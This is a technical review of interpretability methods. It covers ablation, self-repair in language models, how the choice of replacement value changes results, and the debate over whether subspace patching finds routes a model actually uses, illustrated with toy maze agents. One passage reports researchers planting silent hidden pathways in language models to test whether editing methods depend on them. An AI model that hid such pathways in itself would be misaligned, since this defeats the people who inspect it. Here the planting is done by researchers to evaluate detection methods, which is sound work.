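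A set of n components has 2^n subsets, because each component can be either intact or ablated. *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values*, a brain-imaging study, could compute exact Shapley values because its seven subnetworks have only 128 subsets. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled because their 19 neurons have 524,288. The 11 cheese-tracking channels have 2,048, so testing every subset in 200 mazes would take about 410,000 runs of a fairly small network. Those runs would show how the 11 channels compensate for one another, but they would not reveal routes outside those channels. All 128 channels in that layer have about 3.4 × 10^38 subsets, which is too many to test.

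Testing only pairs of those 128 channels would take 8,128 ablations, but would miss any function that three or more channels can each perform. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the component with the largest effect. Overdetermination can make this search fail at its first step. In the toy agent, none of the three single ablations changes the action, so the results give no basis for starting with h1 rather than h3.

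A researcher can sometimes find redundant units by zeroing all of them and then restoring each one alone. With all three units zeroed, restoring h1 or h2 makes the agent go left, but restoring h3 does not. This method fails if an agent needs at least one of h1 and h2 and also at least one of h3 and h4. Removing any single unit from the intact agent then has no effect, and neither does restoring any single unit to the fully ablated one, so the researcher has to test combinations of units to find the structure.

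Ablating a direction instead of individual units can also reduce the compute needed. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which ablating one readable unit had a negligible effect on the predictions, because training had spread the same feature over many units. Ablating the feature's direction removes the feature from all of those units at once. For the same reason, the toy agent's turn changed only when the edit was along the direction of the probe that weighted all three units equally.

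Testing a variable by ablation requires finding the right direction and confirming that the variable is gone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an attempt to remove a yes-or-no variable from two layers of a language model by removing two, four or eight directions. At layer 32, the probe's score for the variable fell to about 0.6, but at layer 24 it stayed between 0.91 and 1.00, and removing eight directions worked less well than removing four. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model used the variable.

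## Self-repair after ablation

Redundant components can do the same job side by side, as h1 and h2 do in the toy agent. But in some networks, ablating one component changes what later components contribute, and the change offsets part of the damage. This is called self-repair, and like redundancy, it can make an important component look dispensable.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the difference between two changes:

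self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

The total effect, Δlogit, is the change in the correct next word's score when everything downstream can respond to the ablation. ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct contribution to that score. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

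Plain redundancy gives a value of zero. In the earlier example, h1 and h2 each add 6 to a total, so zeroing h1 lowers the total by 6, which is h1's direct contribution.

Self-repair can also be negative. In the earlier example of a maze agent that scores "left" as A + B, with B equal to half of A, ablating A has a direct effect of −4 and a total effect of −6, so self-repair is −2. Rushing and Nanda regard such cases as downstream breakage, in which later components work worse after the ablation.

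### Repair and erasure

A positive value does not show that a backup took over. McGrath and colleagues make this point with a model small enough to work through by hand. Its output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is a later component. Two different rules for f keep the output constant when x is set to 0:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

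For an input of 3, the rules give these results:

| Rule | f, intact | Output, intact | f after setting x to 0 | Output after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases the direct effect is −3 and the total effect is 0, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 3. Under erasure, f already cancels x in the intact network, so x makes no net difference to the output. Under self-repair, x supplies the whole output before the ablation. A researcher can distinguish the two by checking whether the later component opposes the earlier one in an unedited run.

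Erasure can also be partial. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the score falls by 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

### The Hydra effect

An early example came from GPT-2 Small, a language model released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model continues with "John". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior, known as indirect object identification, to a small set of attention heads. Some of these heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. After the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying.

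McGrath and colleagues tested whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated each layer in turn by replacing its activations with activations from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after. They expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

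In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted later layers' compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Almost all of the compensation there came from multilayer perceptrons lowering the answer's score by less. Very little came from attention layers taking over, so the study's strongest statistical evidence is mostly evidence of erasure.

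Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla 7B self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, which has a similar effect.

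### Imperfect repair and normalization

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of prompts written for one task. For Pythia-1B, for example, the text was a million words and word fragments from the model's training data. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation.

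Some repair occurred even when no attention head or multilayer perceptron came after the ablated head. It came from normalization, a step in which the network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its overall size. If ablating a head shrinks the residual stream, S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. With no other component responding, the change in the correct word's score is

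Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor applies to the whole score, so it offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 even though no component has taken over the head's function.

Averaged over many layers, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%.

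Anti-erasure explains more of the repair. In a late layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of the change, and they had typically suppressed the correct word before the ablation. These neurons varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair in more than 16% of the cases examined.

Rushing and Nanda also consider a more speculative explanation, in which each layer receives a draft of the answer and corrects its remaining errors. If an early head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed remains in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. Consistent with this, backup name movers began copying names when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. But some common types of head do not seem to be repaired at all. The researchers concluded that self-repair probably has no single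 mechanism.

### Self-repair as the release of a standing response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already respond to the strength of an earlier signal in the intact network, usually by opposing it. An ablation weakens the signal, so the opposition weakens too.

They gave four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect behind the answer "true" or "false". The researchers set these neurons to a series of values and described each value v by its dose:

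λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, at which the neuron favors neither answer. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, which is the full signal for the wrong answer.

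At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit r, such as a neuron, supported the correct answer. They did so by swapping in the unit's activation from the other statement and recording how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line, which they call an affine law:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The term own_r is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope γ_r is the unit's response to them. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own_r is −1.79 and γ_r is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 at a dose of 1, in the intact model, and −1.79 at a dose of 0. The contribution rises by 1.16 when the core signal disappears, which looks like repair, but it is still negative, so it still counts against the correct answer.

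Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 units with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They chose units whose weights are linked to words about truth or falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models. The test also checked only whether each slope differed from zero, not whether the response was linear.

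To test the shape separately, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions accounted for 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. However, interpolating between neighboring measurements was more accurate, and slightly curved fits were better still. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses leveled off. The results support a smooth response between 1 and −1 better than an exactly straight one.

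A smooth response is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal falls below a fixed level and then switches on. But the measurements are averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model. If the backup switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still look smooth.

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers. The strongest response by far came from a head already known to suppress whichever word the model is about to predict. Two of the other three heads had slopes close to zero. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers set the suppressing head's dose along with the name movers' dose.

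This is good evidence that much apparent repair is a response already present in the intact network, but it does not establish the claim that repair has a single explanation. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three units the researchers checked, which seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But for this check the researchers swapped in the opposite answer's activation, which need not shrink the residual stream, and Ahmad and colleagues do not extend the result to ablations that delete a signal. They also do not rule out components that activate only after an ablation. Their main experiments cover one task, at the single position where the model gives its answer.

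### Finding the components that compensate

Whichever mechanism is at work, ablating components one at a time is a poor way to find those that compensate, since they may have little effect until something else fails. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead measure how much a component's importance grows after other components are removed. The method has four steps:

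1. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how much the model's output changes.
2. Ablate a chosen set of primary heads, such as the name movers.
3. With the primary heads still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3.

The output here is the whole probability distribution over the next word, so the method does not require the right answer. The number of runs grows with the number of heads rather than the much larger number of pairs of heads.

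The researchers tested the conditional score on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, reports 0.33 for single ablations and 0.91 for the conditional score. A revised version reports 0.60 and 0.94. When the researchers held the normalization divisors at their original values, the ROC-AUC for the conditional score rose to 0.98, so normalization does not explain why the score finds the backups.

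A high score alone does not establish self-repair. In the toy agent, zeroing h2 has an effect only after h1 is removed, so the score marks h2 as a backup even though h2's value does not depend on h1. The score for h3 is correctly zero.

A further test distinguishes redundancy from self-repair. The researchers ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. In the toy agent, holding h2 at its original value would make no difference. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the name movers alone lowered the model's preference for the correct name from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backup heads fixed as well lowered it by a further 0.57, so the change in the backup heads accounted for part of the repair.

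The backup heads were already helping before the ablation, when their direct contribution was 0.57, and it rose gradually to 1.68 as the researchers removed more name movers. This is compatible with the account of Ahmad and colleagues, because a unit with a negative slope can support the answer throughout. If own_r is 1.7 and γ_r is −1.1, the contribution is 0.6 in the intact model and 1.7 at a dose of 0. "Counterweight" is a confusing name for this unit because it never opposes the answer in that range.

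Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from. When it had to find that set itself, its ROC-AUC in the first version was at most 0.60. It also predicts repair only modestly well in other tasks. Across 12 further tests in GPT-2 Small and other settings, the rank correlation between its score and each head's contribution to repair averaged 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of them.

### How the replacement value changes the result

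The size of an ablation's effect, and of any repair, depends on what replaces the ablated activation. Suppose the later Qwen neuron, which has a slope of −1.16, responds to the neuron whose activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The table shows how much the later neuron's contribution would rise when the model judges the true statement.

| Replacement | Value | Dose | Rise in the later neuron's contribution |
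|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of a set that is three-quarters true | 5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Mean of a balanced set | 4 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | 2.32 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | Outside the range where the law holds |

An experimenter could thus report no repair, moderate repair or a lot of repair in the same network. The dose also varies between inputs. When GPT-2 Small's two main name movers were mean-ablated, the dose averaged close to 0, but for one of the heads it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of cases. This variation may cause some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

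The choice of replacement value also affects normalization. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the words where it had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation reduced the normalization divisor in every case, mean ablation in 98.75% of cases and resample ablation in 90.66%. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word. Only normalization came after this head, so a backup component could not have caused the increase.

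*Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. In the maze network, filling the cheese-tracking channels with values from another maze removes the cheese's true position and supplies a wrong one. An agent that then heads for the wrong square may be responding correctly to the false position.

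To reduce spoofing, the paper replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. A constant carries no information about the current input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 Small, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to a typical component therefore came from the replacement value.

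Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant does not remove self-repair from the result, because later layers can still respond to the constant. This method is suitable for measuring how well the network could perform without the component's information, but it can understate what the component does in an ordinary run.

### What a small total effect means

A small total effect shows that the output changes little when a component is removed and the others respond. It does not show that the component is unimportant in the intact network. Different measures answer different questions:

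| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much does the component itself add to the output in this run? | Direct effect |
| How much does the output change without it? | Total effect |
| How much do later changes offset the loss? | Total effect minus direct effect |
| Was a later component opposing it before the ablation? | The later component's contribution in the intact run |
| Which components matter more once it is gone? | Conditional co-ablation |
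| Does a change in those components carry the repair? | The same ablation with those components held at their original outputs |

If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something offset the loss. The later components' contributions in the intact run help to distinguish erasure from a backup. If both effects are small, the component may still matter by supplying information that later components can also get elsewhere. Repair is usually incomplete, so a search based on total effects will still find many of the most important components, but it is more likely to misjudge those near the cutoff.

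### Self-repair and recovery in agents

The detailed evidence for self-repair comes from language models, most of them small by current standards. No published test appears to compare direct and total effects in a reinforcement-learning policy. The closest suggestion comes from Othello-GPT. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that edits to the model's board representation changed its predicted moves only when they covered enough layers. The paper proposes self-repair as one explanation, but also notes that later layers may have used unedited information left in the residual stream.

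The usual formula would not work for the maze network's cheese-tracking channels because they affect the action only through later layers. Holding all those layers fixed would make the channels' direct effect zero by definition. A researcher could instead ablate the channels while holding a chosen group of later channels at their original values. If this did more damage than the ablation alone, the later channels had been compensating. If it did less, they had been passing on the ablated signal.

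Meyes and colleagues' pole-balancing agent shows why surviving an ablation does not establish self-repair. After an ablation in the agent's first layer, the remaining units in that layer receive the same observation as before, so their values cannot change in response within a single step. Units in the second layer could have adjusted, but the experiment did not measure their contributions.

An agent may also keep its score after ablation because it never depended on the ablated components, which leaves nothing to repair. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents that play Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. One scored 21.1 with no active neurons in either of the layers tested, because fixed constants in the network made it always move up. Ablating those layers barely changed its score. Another agent scored 20.8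 with five active neurons in the first of these layers, and removing them reduced its score to zero. Successful agents scored over 33. Changing the traffic and watching the agent's actions would help distinguish a policy that ignores traffic from one that switches to a backup mechanism after ablation.

Unlike a language model producing one word, an agent can also recover by observing its surroundings again. Suppose an ablation makes the maze agent turn away from the cheese. At the next step it receives a new picture, and it may turn back even if no component compensated for the ablation. The wrong turn would then not show up in the success rate. *Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) reports that damaged controllers still reached their target by a slightly worse route. That result alone cannot show whether other units changed their contributions or the controller corrected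 its course as it moved.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes a robot's individual decisions from its eventual success. In one task, the robot has to return a block to whichever of two trays it came from. Both trays are empty by then, so the robot can identify the correct one only from memory. A policy called Mem-0 completed this task in all 20 ordinary trials. The researchers then constructed 64 pairs of histories that ended with the same current input but called for different trays. Changing the history changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs, but the policy chose the correct tray for both histories under every random seed in only 20 pairs.

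The researchers scored each movement before the robot could observe its result and plan again. Ablation experiments need the same precaution when the claim concerns a particular decision. They should give the intact and ablated policies the same observation and internal memory, then compare their first action scores. Running the rest of the episode also measures recovery. After a robot's memory is cleared, new observations start to refill it. In a block-swapping task, those observations were not enough, but restoring a small protected part of the old memory recovered 38.9 percentage points of the success rate lost to the researchers' memory faults.

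## Internal edits with effects that behavioral tests do not show

Editing an agent's internal activations can also reveal an effect that a behavioral test does not. Suppose switching a lamp on in a maze never changes which way an agent turns, but editing the activations that seem to represent the lamp does. Both findings can be true for any of three reasons. The edit may affect the action through a pathway that the intact agent does not use. The lamp may influence the action through two pathways whose effects cancel. Or the behavioral test may have missed the situations in which the lamp matters. The maze agents that illustrate these explanations are invented, but the experiments were done on language models.

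### Edits that open an unused route

Suppose an agent has two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 when a lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and b is always 0. The agent turns left if b is above 0.3 and right otherwise, regardless of a. A probe can read the lamp's state perfectly from a.

A researcher can patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If h holds the activations in the current run, s holds those in the source run and v is a direction scaled to length 1, the patched activations are

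h′ = h + [(s − h) · v] v

With the lamp off, h is (0, 0), and the source run with the lamp on has s = (1, 0).

| What the patch copies | Activations (a, b) | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | right |
| a | (1, 0) | right |
| b | (0, 0) | right |
| Both a and b | (1, 0) | right |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | left |
| The part along (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | right |

A patch along (1, 1) takes the change in a and adds half of it to b. The lamp itself never changes b, so the behavioral test correctly shows that the turn does not depend on the lamp.

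Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like *a* "causally disconnected" and one like *b* "dormant". They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name task, in which the model completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. To do this, it uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the multilayer perceptron in layer 8 contributes little to this task. But the researchers trained a direction there with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the output the experimenter wants. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name.

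| What the patch copies | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

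Patching the trained direction in the perceptron cut the lead, the difference between the two names' scores, by almost half, but patching the whole perceptron, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the perceptron's output weights multiply by zero. When they removed the part of the residual stream direction that does not influence the name movers, most of that direction's effect remained.

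The researchers then searched for a direction in a perceptron with random weights, adding the resulting change in its output to the real perceptron's output. This direction reduced the lead even more. The random perceptron had learned nothing about names, so such a direction can exist merely because a layer lies between two components that pass information from one to the other.

### The dispute over subspace patching

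Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Their strongest argument uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The third unit clearly carries x to the output. If the input is 1, patching h3 from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the same run gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, although this direction combines h1, which does not affect the output, with h2, which is normally always 0.

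Removing the ignored part of a direction is supposed to expose such cases. For h3, removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8. The direction therefore fails the check, even though both sides consider it faithful.

The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining vector at its original length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the output 5. But the rescaled check also gives 5 for (1, 1, 0), so it still doesn't distinguish the two directions. The network's single output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so only that direction can remain after the removal. The perceptron in GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so the check is better able to distinguish directions there.

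Wu and colleagues also regard a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything, since the model gets the name right about 92% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components normally share the signal, so removing half of the lead through just one of them is significant. If convincing examples turned up, Wu and colleagues would consider them evidence of "latent causal structure" in the network.

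Makelov and colleagues concede that what counts as dormant depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer can make (1, 1, 0) the axis that carries the signal. They answer that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Both sides can accept the measurements. As Wu and colleagues emphasize, editing along the trained direction can shift the model's answer, but this does not show that the intact model uses the perceptron to pass on the order of the names. The whole-perceptron patch is better evidence on that question because it copies every change that the new order causes in the layer. That patch moved the answer slightly the wrong way.

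### Comparing an edit with a patch of the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make this comparison into a general test. Let Δ be the change in the activations at some location when the input changes, and let w be the sensitivity of the output score to each activation. For small changes, the two kinds of patch have these effects:

Whole state: w · Δ

Direction v: (w · v)(v · Δ)

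The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. In the lamp example, patching along (1, 1) raises b by 0.5 and patching along (1, −1) lowers it by 0.5, for a total of 0. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions together move the score the opposite way.

The largest effect any one direction can have is ½(w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖). In the lamp example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (1, 0), so the maximum is 0.5, which the direction (1, 1) reaches. A method that optimizes a direction for a large effect will therefore tend to find the unused route.

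Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patches at 18,221 locations in six small language models and found that DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although the whole-state patch had no significant effect in the expected direction, even when combined with one other part of the layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. About three quarters of their combined size came from changes in how strongly later positions attended to each part of the text. When the researchers instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole-state patch, most of the excess over that patch disappeared.

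A direction can be right even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. This also happened with the trained direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which other tests supported. A direction is more suspect when patching the whole state has no effect. Even then it may be right, because two real paths may cancel within the location, or the variable may act only through several parts of the layer together.

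Researchers can also search for directions without optimizing for their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that carry as little information about one another as possible, and argues that this avoids dormant routes. In the lamp example, the readings along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are always equal, so the method would not separate them. But two real paths that both track the lamp also carry information about each other, so the method might merge them.

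### Activations outside their natural range

No lamp setting produces the activations (0.5, 0.5). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common kinds of edit, including DAS, often produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the change or respond only to a property that the edit preserves. For example, if later layers use only an activation's sign, changing the activation from 7 to 3 does not affect the output, even if 3 never naturally occurs alongside the other activations. The edit could still mislead a researcher about what happens in the layers between the edit and the output.

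Their example of a harmful edit is a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One of its units outputs h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 if this sum is positive and 0 otherwise. On the natural inputs, the sum is 0 for class A and −1 or −2 for class B, so the unit always outputs 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum is now 0.5, and this unit alone changes the answer to A. On the other class B input, (0, 0, 1, 1), the same edit changes the answer through a unit that class A inputs also activate. Both cases would count equally toward a success rate.

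Distance from natural activations does not reliably identify harmful edits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which edits relied on them. One task was to choose between "he" and "she". When a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of successful edits by distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mostly on it. Yet successful edits that needed a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that did not.

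A test on later layers worked better. The researchers forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure identified successes that needed a planted pathway, with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00, when individual neurons had left their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the ROC-AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

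In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods. But when the researchers barred DAS from using the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of the successful edits on a task of choosing singular or plural verbs. The flagged edits are only suspected cases, because the true mechanism is unknown. The low rate for standard methods is also limited evidence that such edits are rare, since the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

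Changing how DAS trains can reduce the problem. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalized unnatural activity in later layers, and the share of "he" or "she" successes that relied on a planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%. When they also prevented DAS from using the model's genuine direction, it succeeded less often, but nearly all of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathway.

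### Paths that cancel

An agent can also use a variable internally even though its action does not depend on that variable overall. Suppose the lamp affects the agent through two paths, P and Q. When the lamp is on, P adds 1 to a score and Q subtracts 1. When the lamp is off, both add 0. The agent turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the total score.

| Lamp | Edit | P | Q | Probability of turning left |
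|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| On | None | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| On | Zero P | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| On | Zero Q | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| On | Zero both | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Switching the lamp on does not change behavior, but ablating either path while the lamp is on has a large effect. P and Q both change when the lamp comes on, unlike b in the agent with the unused route.

To test for cancellation, a researcher can hold one path at its lamp-off value and then switch the lamp on. With Q held at 0, switching the lamp on raises the probability of turning left from 50% to 73%. In the agent with the unused route, switching the lamp on while holding either a or b fixed never changes the turn.

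The researcher has to choose the paths on independent grounds, such as that they run through different attention heads. If any direction can count as a path, the two explanations become hard to distinguish. For instance, switching the lamp on while holding the part of (a, b) along (1, −1) at its lamp-off value gives (0.5, 0.5), the same result as the patch along (1, 1).

Makelov and colleagues think their trained direction is unlikely to be half of a cancelling pair, partly because they found directions like it even with random weights, and partly because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. If the direction were half of a pair, every perceptron between two communicating components would also contain such a pair, but most perceptrons seem to play little part in any given task.

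Partial cancellation does occur. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the activations at two words in short movie reviews, the adjective and the verb. In two layers of Pythia-410M, this changed the model's judgment 120 to 122% as much as changing the entire input did. Patching every position in a layer gives exactly 100%, so the other positions must have partly cancelled the effect of these two. The researchers had not trained a direction for this test, so training cannot explain the excess. Pythia-410M was the only one of seven models in which the two-word patch exceeded 100%.

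Exact cancellation may also fail when the variable takes a new value. Suppose P levels off at 1 but Q keeps falling as the lamp gets brighter. If the lamp is bright enough to make Q equal −2, the probability of turning left falls to 27%. A behavioral test that used only one brightness would miss this.

### Behavioral tests that are too narrow

Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, an agent might respond to the lamp only when a locked door is in view. If 5% of mazes have a locked door in them, a test in 20 random mazes has a 36% chance of including no maze with a locked door, and a test in 60 mazes has a 5% chance.

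Researchers can use the results of the internal edit to choose new behavioral tests. If the edit changes the agent's turn mainly in mazes with locked doors, they can build more of those mazes and switch the real lamp on and off in them.

A behavioral test may also miss an effect because it records only the agent's action. Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest score, "right" has a score of 1, and switching the lamp on lowers the score for "left" from 3 to 1.5. The agent turns left whether the lamp is on or off. An edit with twice the lamp's effect lowers the score for "left" from 3 to 0, so the agent turns right. Recording the scores would show that the lamp and the edit both lower the score for "left".

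Scores can also make a trivial effect look important. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an edit lowers the probability a model assigns to the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025. This halves the name's lead in log-odds, but the model still chooses that name. Reporting scores and choices for both the lamp and the edit prevents a difference in measurement from looking like a conflict.

Researchers can also test edits too narrowly. Grant and colleagues added a context value to their small network that can lead to a third class, C, when it is high enough. At a context value of 0.5, the edit that activates the silent unit changes the answer from B to A, as intended. At 0.9, the edited network answers C, although all the natural inputs would keep their original classes.

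### Looking for a natural input that uses the route

An edit that changes the action proves that a route from activations to action can work, but not that the intact agent uses it. An unedited input that produces the same activations and the same action would prove that it does. For the agent with two activations, this means finding a maze in which b rises above 0.3 and the agent turns left. Perhaps b responds to a flashing lamp, which the original test did not include. The agent would then sometimes use the route, and the behavioral test would have been too narrow to show it.

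How much the activations need to match depends on the edit. If the edited activations are the only input to later layers, an exact match guarantees the same action scores. If the match covers only one component or direction, the agent might choose the same action using other activations. The researcher can check this by resetting the matching part to its usual value during the natural run. If resetting b to 0 makes the agent turn right, the agent was using b.

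A failed search is less conclusive. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle whether any input could activate the routes that DAS found at the 4,300 locations. Even Liu and Chen's planted pathways were known to be inactive only on the prompts used to build them, and other text might activate them. If no maze in a large and varied set makes b rise above 0.3, the researcher can conclude that the agent does not use the route in mazes of that kind.

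## Correct internal solutions that the chosen action overrides

The person-following robots' activations contained a decodable direction that had almost no effect on their turns. In other cases, a mechanism does affect the action scores but another influence outweighs it, as r outweighed h1 and h2 in the toy agent. Suppose a chess network has to choose between a winning sacrifice and a safe retreat. Look-ahead adds 2 to the score of the sacrifice, and a general tendency toward caution adds 3 to the score of the retreat. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

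| Mechanisms at work | Score for the sacrifice | Score for the retreat | Probability of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead only | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Look-ahead and caution | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Caution only | 0 | 3 | 5% |

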